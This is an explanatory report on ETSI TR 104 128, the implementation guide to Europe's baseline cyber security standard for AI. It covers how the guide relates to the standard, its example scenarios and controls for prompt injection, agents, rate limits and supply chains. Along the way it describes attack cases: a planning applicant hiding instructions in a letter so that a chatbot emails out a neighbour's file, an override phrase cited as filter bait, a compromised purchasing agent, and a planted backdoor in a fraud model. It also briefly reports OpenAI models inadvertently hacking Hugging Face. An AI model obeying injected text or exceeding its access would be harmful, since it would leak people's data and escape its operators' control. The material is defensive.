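# ETSI TR 104 128, the implementation guide to the baseline cyber security standard for AI

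## Where the guide comes from and what standing it has

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI TR 104 128, 2025) is a free 74-page technical report on how to protect artificial intelligence from cyber attack. It accompanies a shorter document, the baseline standard, which sets out 72 numbered provisions, such as keeping an inventory of models and datasets or testing a system before its release. The guide has an entry for every provision. A typical entry contains the provision's text, the threats it addresses, one or more example measures, notes on how four imagined organisations might carry out those measures, and further reading.

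ETSI wrote the guide for large companies and government departments, but also for independent developers, small firms, charities and local authorities, including those that only plan to buy an AI service. In the legal notice at the front, however, ETSI directs the content "solely to professionals" with enough experience to interpret it, and does not warrant that it is accurate, sufficient or in line with any law. The notice is boilerplate, but a small charity that follows one of the guide's examples exactly still has no assurance from ETSI that the example is enough.

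### Report, specification, standard

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association based in Sophia Antipolis, France. Its technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) produced both the guide and the baseline standard, but the two have different standing.

The guide is a Technical Report, an informative document that contains explanation and advice but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. A Technical Specification contains requirements that an organisation can claim to meet. A European Standard also contains requirements, but national standards bodies must review and approve its text. They then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

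The verbs distinguish the standard's provisions from the guide's examples. In ETSI's documents, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation (ETSI bans "must" outside direct quotations). The guide lists near the front the verbs that have a fixed meaning in it, and "shall" is not among them. Any "shall" in an entry therefore belongs to the provision ETSI is quoting, not to the example underneath. An assessor has no grounds for marking an organisation down because it ignored an example, and ETSI notes that other solutions, or variants of the examples, can meet the provisions.

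### Roles, phases and principles

In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the specification that the guide explains, the committee sorts everyone concerned with an AI system into five groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System Operators deploy a system in their infrastructure or maintain it, and the term includes contractors who do this for others.
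- Data Custodians control permissions for the data a system uses, and its integrity. One system can have several.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected Entities have a definition that reads like a slip, since it covers people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". ETSI probably means those whom a system touches although they do not use it themselves.

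One organisation can hold several roles. A firm that fine-tunes a model and runs it in its own business is both a Developer and a System Operator, and must meet the provisions for both. Nearly all the duties fall on Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians. End-users have one duty, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (provision 5.2.1-4), and Affected Entities have none. Academics who build systems purely for research, with no plan to deploy them, are outside the intended audience.

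The provisions are grouped under 13 principles, and the principles under five phases of a system's life. The table below also shows how many provisions under each principle are requirements and how many are recommendations. These counts are not ETSI's own, and are based on whether the first such word in each provision is "shall" (a requirement) or "should" (a recommendation).

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
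|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design the system for security as well as functionality and performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
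| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication and processes for End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
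| End of life | 13. Ensure proper data and model disposal | 2 | 0 |
| | **All 72 provisions** | **49** | **23** |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, so most of them apply before anyone uses the system. Four of the 49 "shall" provisions also contain a "should". Under 5.1.2-7, for instance, an organisation "shall" carry out due diligence on an external provider but only "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the standard.

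About two thirds of the provisions are requirements, but the recommendations are concentrated in areas where a reader might expect requirements. Under principle 4, on human responsibility, only one of the five provisions is a "shall", and it applies only where an organisation already counts human oversight among its risk controls. An organisation could therefore build a system with no human oversight and still meet every requirement under that principle. Under testing, Developers shall test what they release and System Operators shall test before they deploy, but using independent testers is a "should", as is checking that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the model or its training data. Under monitoring, System Operators are required to keep logs but only recommended to read them.

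In the guide, ETSI writes that AI supply chain stakeholders follow the recommendations, which are worded with "should", unless they are not appropriate, for example because of the type of model in use. So an organisation that skips one ought to have a reason, and would do well to write it down.

### From a UK code to a European Standard

The guide's text originated in the British government. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called for views on a draft code of practice with 12 principles, and respondents asked for practical guidance on how to apply it. On 31 January 2025 the department published the finished Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (the UK Code), which is voluntary and has 13 principles. An implementation guide (the UK guide) came out the same day.

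The department had commissioned the UK guide from John Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at the technology company Kainos. Officials from the department and from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, reviewed each draft. The plan was international from the start. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains that the UK Code would be the basis for a global ETSI standard, already numbered TS 104 223, and that the UK guide would also go to ETSI.

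On 23 April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced the specification, which has 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" (the specification calls these provisions). The guide followed in May, within four months of the UK publication. Anyone searching for the guide may also find the number TR 102 123, which *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025), a set of slides by the committee's chair, gives for what looks like the same guide. The title there is different, but the description is nearly identical.

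ETSI republished its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the standard was adopted on the last day. CADE reports that ETSI presented it in January 2026 as the first globally applicable European Standard on AI cyber security. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists its edition as valid from 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards (2026) dates the Slovenian edition to 6 January 2026.

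A standard remains voluntary after national adoption unless a law or contract refers to it. The Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directives or regulations.

For users of the guide, the European Standard changes little. A side-by-side reading of the 72 provisions shows no difference in wording between the April specification and the December standard, but ETSI did change the material around them. In April it had listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the specification. These included a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and an Amazon white paper, which were odd requirements for an organisation such as a local council. In December ETSI moved all 21 to the list of optional reading and added a pointer to TS 104 216, its specification for conformity assessment. In both editions, the definition of End-users refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over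 from the British text that ETSI never introduces.

### What ETSI changed in the UK guide

I compared a fair sample of the guide line by line with Sotiropoulos's text, covering the opening pages, the entries under principle 1 and the first entry under principle 2. The sample is very largely his text, with the four scenarios and most of the examples copied almost word for word. ETSI replaced the four-column table with numbered clauses and renumbered the provisions, so 1.2.2 in the UK Code is 5.1.1-2.2 in ETSI's documents. The first three digits give the clause of the baseline standard that contains the principle.

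Many edits replace British wording with general wording. For staff training at a company with a chatbot, Sotiropoulos asked for at least the guidelines of the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. The guide changes this to "national guidelines", which suits European readers but leaves them to find out which guidelines those are. But an ICO risk toolkit, the standards of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation still appear in the guide, so readers outside the UK will need to substitute local equivalents fairly often.

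ETSI also added a recommendation to use ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems, when reviewing business requirements before a decision to build. It added definitions of three terms from product safety: "harm", "hazard" and "hazardous situation". Harm includes injury, damage to property or the environment, and interference with a person's fundamental rights. ETSI uses these terms in the entry on external components (5.1.2-4), where it warns that security risks can lead to hazardous situations. For a manufacturer whose product contains a bought-in model, this links the security assessment to the safety assessment it already has to make.

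Some changes are less significant than they look. For example, ETSI replaced "may" with "can" throughout the sample, presumably because "may" has a fixed meaning in its drafting rules. The same replacement probably explains why the guide later says that organisations without an inventory "can not be able to provide protection".

One of ETSI's edits does change the meaning. In the UK guide, the government expects organisations to follow the Code's recommendations unless they are "not applicable because of the type of model(s)" in use. ETSI changed "not applicable" to "not appropriate" and made the type of model only an example of a reason. This allows more exceptions and leaves more to the judgement of whoever is checking.

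### Quotations that do not match the standard

Each entry in the guide begins with the provision in quotation marks, credited to TS 104 223. In several places the quotation differs from what ETSI published in TS 104 223 a month earlier. These are the ones that could matter:

| Provision | Quotation in the guide | Baseline standard, both editions |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1, training content | reviewed and updated "where necessary" | reviewed and updated |
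| 5.1.2-1, assessment before building | "potential" AI security risks | "associated" AI security risks |
| 5.2.2-2, protecting an API | "appropriate controls" | "controls" |
| 5.2.5-1, testing before release | everything "released" | everything released "to System Operators and/or End-users" |
| 5.4.2-3, monitoring internal states | where "they feel this could" help | where "this could" help |

For 5.1.1-1 and 5.1.2-1, the guide uses the same words as the UK guide. The most likely explanation is that ETSI worked from the British text and did not update every quotation when the specification became final. The differences are small. "Where necessary" and "they feel" give an organisation more discretion than the standard does, while the guide's version of 5.2.5-1 is broader than the standard's. An organisation that copies provisions into a contract or an audit checklist should take them from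 the baseline standard. The guide's quotation of 5.1.2-7 has providers adhering to "the present document", which looks like a reference to the guide but means the baseline standard.

### Annex A

ETSI added an annex that has no counterpart in the UK guide's plan. The annex lists the 13 principles in a table, with the committee's comments and the relevant ETSI documents for each, which makes it useful as a reading list. The committee refers to ETSI's Critical Security Controls, a general catalogue of defences, for the inventory of assets under principle 5, and to TR 104 030, which adapts those controls to AI. It names TR 104 048, on the security of training data, for the supply chain, and it names TR 104 066 for testing.

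The comments are less enthusiastic than the rest of the guide, and they read as if engineers were commenting on a list someone else had written. According to the comments, raising awareness (principle 1) is "not something that particularly impacts an SDO" (a standards development organisation), and the balance between security and performance (principle 2) applies to all systems, with or without AI. On human responsibility (principle 4), the comment is that one can reasonably argue that every system has its own risks, which need full consideration. The comments also describe security updates (principle 11) as "not specific to AI".

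In its comment on principle 3, the committee disagrees with the Code's recommendation to identify an attacker's motivation, objecting that such assessments "are often inaccurate before the act". No provision in the baseline standard mentions motivation, so the comment seems to address some other version of the text. On disposal (principle 13), the committee writes that if a system contains personal data, the operator may also need to delete part of the data and update the model when an affected user asks. The standard's two provisions on disposal cover only transferring models and data and retiring a whole system.

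None of this weakens the provisions, since an annex to an informative report cannot change a standard. But the annex does help a security team decide where to focus. In the committee's view, ordinary software security practice already covers most of what updates require, and an organisation with a working patch process can extend it to AI instead of creating a separate one.

### Which edition to use in late 2026

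The first edition of the guide, version 1.1.1, was published in May 2025. ETSI wrote it before the European Standard, EN 304 223, existed, so every entry cites TS 104 223. This makes little difference because the provisions kept their numbers and wording, so the guide's entry for 5.2.2-5 also works for 5.2.2-5 in EN 304 223. ETSI can revise the guide at any time, and the European Standard refers to it without a version number, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. A user should check ETSI's online catalogue for a newer version before citing 1.1.1.

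Organisations that work to the UK Code should also check which edition they are using. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote, in an article on WiredGov, that the UK Code "will soon be updated" to align with EN 304 223. The January 2025 edition has the older wording, including "where necessary" in provision 1.1. A supplier that promises to follow "the Code" should therefore give the edition's date, and a customer that wants the European text should ask for EN 304 223 by number.

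## Choosing a scenario and designing the system

Clause 6, which contains the entries for the 72 provisions, takes up 54 of the guide's 74 pages. Most readers can look up the provision they have to meet and read only the paragraph for the scenario closest to their own organisation.

### How to read an entry

The entry for provision 5.1.2-6, on the permissions an AI system has in other systems, is typical. ETSI quotes the provision, then warns under "Related threats/risks" that an attacker could make the system expose data or widen the attacker's access. Under "Example Measures/Controls", ETSI gives a general measure, here least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its job requires. A paragraph for each scenario and a list of references follow.

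Fifteen entries have two or three measures, each with its own scenario paragraphs. ETSI does not rank the measures or say how many are enough.

The guide's clause numbers don't always match the provision numbers. Provision 5.1.2-6 is in clause 6.2.8, because sub-provisions such as 5.1.2-5.1 have their own clauses, so it is quicker to search the PDF for the provision number. Some measures also seem to be in the wrong place. The second measure under 5.1.3-1.2, which covers unneeded model functions, is about requiring a threat model before deployment, which is more relevant to 5.1.3-1. If an entry looks thin, the entries near it may contain relevant measures.

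### The four scenarios

The four imagined organisations differ in how they obtain and use a model:

- Chatbot App: an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's large language model (LLM), which it reaches through an API, a connection between programs. ETSI's versions are a large enterprise, a small online shop, a hospital and a local council.
- ML Fraud Detection: a mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model, trains it further on more data and hosts the result, which looks for fraudulent payments. The system uses only transaction data, to keep it clear of the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring.
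- LLM Platform: a technology company develops a new multimodal model, one that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it. This scenario is "LLM Provider" in clause 5 and nearly always "LLM Platform" in clause 6.
- Open-Access LLM Model: a small organisation develops a specialised LLM, for example for contract negotiation, releases it openly and earns money from support. Variants are a law firm that combines such a model with its confidential casework and a rural development organisation that advises farmers.

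The choice of scenario depends much more on what an organisation does with a model than on its sector. A hospital that retrains an open model to read scans has more in common with ETSI's example of a fraud detection company than with its example of a hospital with a chatbot.

Many organisations will need guidance from two scenarios. If a council hosts an open model itself instead of paying for an API, the chatbot paragraphs cover its application and the fraud detection paragraphs cover the model. The fraud detection paragraphs include scanning for serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file. The open-access paragraphs also offer advice for small teams, so a charity with a chatbot can use parts of them.

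In clause 6, the chatbot scenario is sometimes a recruitment tool, sometimes a document summariser and sometimes an assistant that orders office supplies. A reader should check which system a paragraph describes before copying its measures.

### "Not applicable", "similar approach" and "regularly"

Seven scenario paragraphs describe an example measure as "not applicable", but in each case the provision itself still applies. Some of the reasons are technical. For instance, the chatbot's makers do not release a model, so they have no cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of files) to publish. Other reasons concern the organisation's size. Under provision 5.1.2-1, the small open-access team has no formal risk management framework, but it records in its wiki how it assesses risks. The team still needs a documented assessment because the provision is a "shall" requirement with no exception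 for small organisations.

At least two dozen paragraphs do little more than refer to another scenario. For role-specific training (5.1.1-1.1), ETSI describes what the chatbot organisation teaches its engineers, head of security, risk officers and IT operations staff. For the other three scenarios, it writes "Similar approach to the Chatbot App example". The fraud detection company would have to add its data scientists, who choose and clean the training data and are well placed to notice poisoning, and replace the suggested LLM checklist with material on attacks against classifiers. Readers who meet "similar approach" generally have to work out which roles, threats and tools differ, and write the example themselves.

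ETSI TR 104 128 defines "regularly" loosely. The frequency depends on risk and operational needs, from continuous, daily or weekly action for high-risk systems to quarterly or annual action for lower-risk ones. This definition applies only to the guide, and the baseline standard uses the word without defining it, for example in 5.1.1-1. An organisation therefore sets its own interval and should record the risk rating behind it, because an assessor has little else to check the interval against.

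### Decisions before building

Under principle 1, all staff need to keep up with AI threats, and developers need training in secure coding for AI. ETSI recommends that large organisations review their training material at least once a year. A small organisation can keep a log of important developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions, and it can train developers through coding standards, code reviews and mentoring.

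Under Principle 2, an organisation deciding whether to build an AI system first documents the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and how it would reduce them (5.1.2-1). ETSI suggests checking whether a simpler model would be enough. For simple summarisation or sentiment analysis, an algorithm made for the task might be more suitable than an LLM. For fraud detection, where the company may have to explain its decisions, ETSI prefers a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to a deep learning model that is harder to interpret. The open-access team chooses between fine-tuning an existing LLM, which is faster but may mean sharing sensitive data with its provider, and building one from scratch, which gives more control but needs strong internal safeguards.

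The Data Custodian joins these discussions if it is part of the Developer's organisation (5.1.2-1.1). It must also ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data (5.1.2-5). A small team may have nobody with that title, so ETSI has the open-access team appoint one of its members to the role. At the fraud detection company, the Data Custodian signs off each use of personal data as a model input after hearing how the model might memorise or leak it.

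For 5.1.2-7, ETSI TR 104 128 also advises asking cloud and LLM providers for evidence that they follow the baseline standard. Where there is none, the open-access team reads the provider's documentation and records its findings, and other organisations could do the same.

Principle 3 covers threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The threat model should cover functions the organisation does not use. If a chatbot handles only text but its model also accepts images, an attacker may try sending images. Developers shall manage the risk from unused functions, for example by blocking them at the API (5.1.3-1.2). They also repeat the threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting, even one as small as a new feedback box (5.1.3-1.1).

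System Operators then decide which risks to treat, taking cost and their risk tolerance into account (5.1.3-1.3). ETSI recommends scoring each risk by impact and likelihood but gives no scale or threshold. In its chatbot example, it rates indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, as High for recruitment and Low for summarising internal documents. This makes sense because applicants write their own CVs and have a reason to cheat. But the Low rating holds only while outsiders cannot get text into the internal documents, so a summariser that also reads forwarded emails or suppliers' reports needs a higher one.

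When Developers cannot resolve a threat, they shall tell System Operators, who shall tell End-users (5.1.3-2). ETSI's example is again a document summariser that may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The Developer warns the operators so that they can add checks on PDF files. The previous entry gives the same function a Low rating, and an organisation that copies that rating should also keep the warning.

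### A worked example: the council's planning chatbot

Clause 5 of ETSI TR 104 128 describes a council that builds and runs a chatbot, which gives guidance on local planning applications and also handles them. The council is therefore both Developer and System Operator. This example does not appear in clause 6, so a real council would have to apply that clause's general entries itself.

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires the council to give the chatbot only the permissions it needs and to assess their risks. ETSI suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm each could do. The assessment should cover connections used in the wrong order or for unintended purposes.

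The second decision, under 5.1.4-1, is what kind of human oversight each action needs. In ETSI's example, a chatbot may book appointments or order office supplies without prior approval, because the impact is low to moderate and staff can override it by cancelling afterwards. Offering customers personalised packages carries high legal and reputational risk, so an operator must approve each offer before it goes out, which ETSI calls "manual release".

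For the council, the result might look like this:

| Connection | Permission | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published planning policies | Read | Wrong guidance if someone tampers with a page | Spot checks by staff |
| Applicants' forms, plans and letters | Read the current applicant's file only | Leak of other people's personal data | Access limit outside the model |
| Site-visit calendar | Book and cancel | Wasted visits, blocked dates | Override afterwards |
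| Email | Send standard receipts, draft the rest | False promises in the council's name, leaked files | Approval before sending, except receipts |
| Case system | Propose a change of status | Lost or delayed applications | Approval before the change |
| Decision notices | Draft | Wrongful approval or refusal | Approval by a planning officer |

Some risks appear only when permissions combine. Reading files and sending email are each fairly harmless, but if the chatbot can do both, an applicant could hide instructions in a letter that make it fetch a neighbour's file and email it out. Limiting the chatbot to the current applicant's file prevents this, even if the model follows the hidden instructions. The council should also switch off any speech functions it does not use. It probably cannot switch off image input, because plans are drawings, so its threat model should cover images.

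ETSI TR 104 128 sorts actions by impact, but whether staff can undo an action matters as much. An officer can cancel a site visit but cannot unsend an email, so the table lists email as needing approval even though most messages are trivial.

Approval works only if the officer reads the draft. In the entry for provision 5.1.4-2, ETSI warns against designs that condition people to click an approve button, and recommends measuring how accurate reviewers are. For a recruitment chatbot, the organisation regularly samples candidates whom the system marked as unsuitable and checks whether staff were right to confirm or overrule it. A council could do the same with draft planning decisions. Once the council counts officers' approval among its risk controls, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to design, verify and maintain technical measures that support the oversight, such as a summary of the facts behind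 each draft.

### Prompt injection and the limits of input validation

To counter prompt injection in the chatbot, ETSI often suggests input validation, which means checking or cleaning text before the model processes it. This appears in the entries on developer training (5.1.1-2.2), withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2), and data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1, as "sanitisation"). The stated aim in 5.2.1-4.1 is to "reduce the risk", but in 5.1.2-2 it is stronger, to "prevent" the attacks.

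The NCSC, the British government's cyber security authority, has since taken a position that makes "prevent" hard to defend. On 8 December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a user types as data, not as a command. An LLM has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or an attacker. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that an LLM may be a poor choice for an application whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

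In the article, David C is particularly sceptical of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. Marking outside content as data makes attacks harder but does not stop them. He places more importance on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model produces. Under one simple rule in the article, an LLM processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. In the council's case, a chatbot reading an applicant's letter could do only what the applicant could, such as look at their own application or book their own site visit.

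I find this more convincing than the guide's chatbot paragraphs because it follows from how LLMs work and does not depend on how good today's filters are. Other parts of the guide agree with it. The entry for 5.1.2-6 says that AI systems' actions are not fully predictable and can be coerced by an attacker, and 5.1.3-4 says that "a higher level of risk will remain" despite controls. In a later example, a chatbot's operators disable its email function after a prompt injection attack, in line with the NCSC's approach. But someone who looks up only 5.1.2-2 will find the filter and not these other passages.

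Input validation is still worthwhile, because restricting file types or message length takes little effort and removes some routes of attack. But an organisation should treat it as a supplement to tight permissions, and an assessor should not accept a filter alone as enough to meet 5.1.2-2.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that decides on actions and carries them out itself, usually through connections to other software. ETSI TR 104 128 defines "agentic systems" and discusses them in the entry for 5.1.2-6. Its override and manual release examples also apply to agents, but it contains little else about them. The European Standard has no provision specific to agents.

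ETSI nevertheless presents the standard as suitable for agentic AI. Cadzow (2026), in *EN 304 223*, a talk on the programme of ETSI's October security conference, described it as "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". The programme also included Horchert (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI*, on attack and defence, but talks add no provisions to the standard. TR 104 159, the follow-up report that ETSI announced with the European Standard, applies the principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes and misinformation. According to Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is setting up a focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control.

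The most useful addition so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the NCSC. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is stricter than ETSI's guide. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

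ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe failures that ETSI's entry does not cover. In one example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. Least privilege under 5.1.2-6 would have limited the damage, but ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn about permissions checked only at start-up, passwords or keys shared by several agents, and agents that accept each other's output without checking it. An organisation with more than one agent should add these points to its risk assessment.

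Planning applications contain personal data, and the decisions have legal effects, so handling them is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. If the council follows the joint guidance, it can let the chatbot answer general questions and perhaps book site visits, but it should not let an agent process applications on its own. A chatbot that only drafts documents for an officer is easier to defend, provided it cannot send or file them itself.

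## Building, running and retiring the system

The provisions under principles 5 to 8 and 10 to 13 cover building, running and disposing of the system. ETSI describes good practice in general terms in most of these entries, but some contain a figure or a named method that a colleague or an assessor can check.

### The guide's numbers

The figures below are all examples. The baseline standard sets no deadlines, retention periods or thresholds, so an organisation can choose its own.

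| Subject | Example in the guide | Scenario | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in third-party components | Patch critical ones within 48 hours, moderate within 14 days, low-risk within 30 days | Chatbot | 5.2.3-1 |
| App packages and containers | Patch weekly | Chatbot | 5.4.1-1 |
| Vulnerability reports from outsiders | Respond within 48 hours | Open-access | 5.2.2-4 |
| Fraud signals | Investigate a 20% spike | Fraud detection | 5.2.2-5 |
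| Model updates | One month's notice, and a month to try the new version | All | 5.2.3-4 |
| Logs | Keep for one year | Chatbot | 5.4.2-1 |
| Logs | Keep for six months | Open-access | 5.4.2-1 |
| Logs | Keep for "X years" | Fraud detection | 5.4.2-1 |
| API requests | Allow "X requests per minute per user" | LLM Platform | 5.2.2-2 |

Some of these need changes before an organisation copies them. The patch times omit "high", which many rating scales place between critical and moderate, so an organisation has to add its own deadline. Weekly patching alone also can't meet the 48-hour target, because a critical flaw made public the day after a patch run would go unfixed for six days unless the team can patch outside the schedule.

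The 20% figure has no baseline. Fraud signals may well rise by 20% in a busy shopping week, so the company has to decide which period to compare against. It should also investigate falls, because an attacker who has found a way past the model reduces the number of fraud signals.

The "X years" is a sensible blank, because financial record-keeping rules differ between countries. The missing request limit is harder to fill.

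### Rate limits

A Developer that offers an API to outsiders shall protect the model against attacks made through that API (5.2.2-2). In the LLM Platform example, a limit on API use is meant to prevent "bulk extraction of model responses", because an attacker could use those responses to build a copy of the model.

If the company sets X at 60 requests a minute, or one a second, a single account could still make 86,400 requests a day. Ten accounts could make 864,000.

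A limit per minute protects the servers from overload but does little against a patient attacker. A daily limit works better, because a cap of 1,000 requests would make one account take 87 days to collect the same 86,400 responses. The company can set the cap a little above what its busiest ordinary customers use, and count requests per customer rather than per account so that nobody gains by opening more accounts.

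ETSI also suggests looking for unusual patterns of use. At the fraud detection company, a burst of queries about high-risk transactions may come from someone testing which payments get through. That person probably needs far fewer queries than someone copying a model, so pattern checks matter more in this case than the query limit.

### Assets, access and environments

All organisations in the three main roles shall keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them (5.2.1-1). The fraud detection company's register lists each model's version, source, training datasets and retraining, and the software libraries it needs.

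Version control (5.2.1-2) keeps every earlier version of these assets. In the chatbot example, only data scientists can access the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), and they must use a second factor to log in. Their changes go through an automated pipeline. The fraud detection company gives data scientists access to training data and machine-learning engineers access to model tuning, and an alert goes off when someone changes a model outside the approved process. An assessor can easily check the alert by asking for an unapproved test change.

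Developers shall also separate development from live operation, and training data that isn't public shall exist only in the training and development environments (5.2.2-3). ETSI recommends anonymised or synthetic transactions for development. In later entries, however, the same company trains its model online in some volatile markets, so the model keeps learning from live payments. Those payments are training data in the live environment, and ETSI does not explain how the company complies. One solution is to copy the payments to the training environment, retrain there and release each new version through the usual approval. The model would adapt more slowly, but the company would always have a previous version to return to.

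Contracts for cloud services should support these controls (5.2.2-6). In ETSI's example, the chatbot's developers stop using an LLM provider that refuses to include encryption, data isolation and a ban on retraining with customer data in the contract.

ETSI names AES-256 for stored transaction data and TLS 1.3 for data in transit. Ciphers become outdated, however. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. An inventory of which algorithm protects each database and connection will make any replacement quicker.

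### Bills of materials, hashes and source records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every software component in a system, with its version and licence. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, the organisation can search the list instead of its code. An SBOM does not cover models or datasets, so a machine-learning bill of materials (ML BOM) adds these, along with parameters and training settings.

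In May 2025 ETSI called machine learning bills of materials (ML BOMs) an emerging field and advised relying on internal model records and file checksums until tools matured. In the guide's examples, a fraud detection company writes its own ML BOM and checks it against approved standards with a script, while an open-access model team publishes a signed one in CycloneDX, a standard format. Provision 5.2.3-1 requires secure supply chain processes but does not mention bills of materials, so an organisation can meet it in other ways.

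Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others. Changing even one character of a file produces a different SHA-256 hash, so users can detect an altered download by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one.

ETSI advises the open-access team to publish its hashes on the model hub, its own website and its Git repository. This is good advice, because an intruder who can replace a model on a hub can probably replace the hash next to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, one of the largest hubs, in July. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer published, so it won't reveal whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

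For public training data, Developers shall document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2). They should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1). If a website announces that attackers altered its pages between 3 and 9 March, a developer needs the collection date to confirm that data it collected in February is unaffected by the attack.

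The standard also recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3). ETSI suggests recording the date, the user and what changed, with an alert when someone edits a prompt that contains safety rules. Skipping this log would be unwise, because 5.1.2-3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that includes how prompts are managed over their life.

### A fraud model without documentation

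In the guide's fraud detection case, a vendor wants to use a model that fails these checks. The model, found on a public hub, produces fewer false positives (legitimate payments flagged as fraud) than any other the vendor has tried. It has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply any details.

Provision 5.2.3-2 requires the vendor to be able to justify its choice of model in writing. ETSI has the vendor record comparisons with other models and explain that few false positives are a selling point in its market. The provision's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. This vendor has alternatives but prefers this model, which is a weaker reason, though the provision doesn't rule that reason out.

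Provision 5.2.3-2.1 then requires a risk assessment and mitigating controls. The vendor scans the file for serialisation attacks, tests whether altered transactions can fool the model, and checks legal compliance. It releases the model in stages, starting with low-risk cases, and watches for anomalies. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing.

The vendor shall share this documentation with End-users (5.2.3-2.2). Users in the staged release receive an accessible document with the reasons and precautions, and an invitation to report suspicious behaviour. Users who join as the release widens need the document too.

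These steps might miss a planted backdoor. For example, the model's author could have trained it to pass any payment that combines a certain type of shop, a certain card and an amount ending in 37 cents. The fraud detection company in ETSI's example rates backdoors as a high risk (5.1.3-1.3), but none of the vendor's tests is designed specifically to find one.

The file scan looks for hidden code, but a backdoor of this kind is in the model's learned parameters. Scans and safe formats aren't fully reliable against hidden code either. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in loading features promoted as secure, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. The vendor should therefore open the file on an isolated machine first.

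Performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing until the trigger appears. Passing a fraudulent payment doesn't add a false positive, so a backdoor wouldn't worsen the false-positive rate that attracted the vendor. The threat extends beyond chatbots and image models. *CatBack* (2025) presents a backdoor for tabular data, the kind used in fraud detection, with a trigger that can combine any types of column.

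Robustness tests could hit the backdoor's trigger only by luck. An attacker can wait until the staged release is over before using it. Monitoring may reveal the losses, but only after the money has gone. The former developers might know how the model was trained, but one of them might have planted the backdoor.

Of the methods made for this problem, the most successful in the US programme was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs a lot of computing power, and Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of model often fail on another. They also call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, so the vendor can't assume that further training on its own data will remove it.

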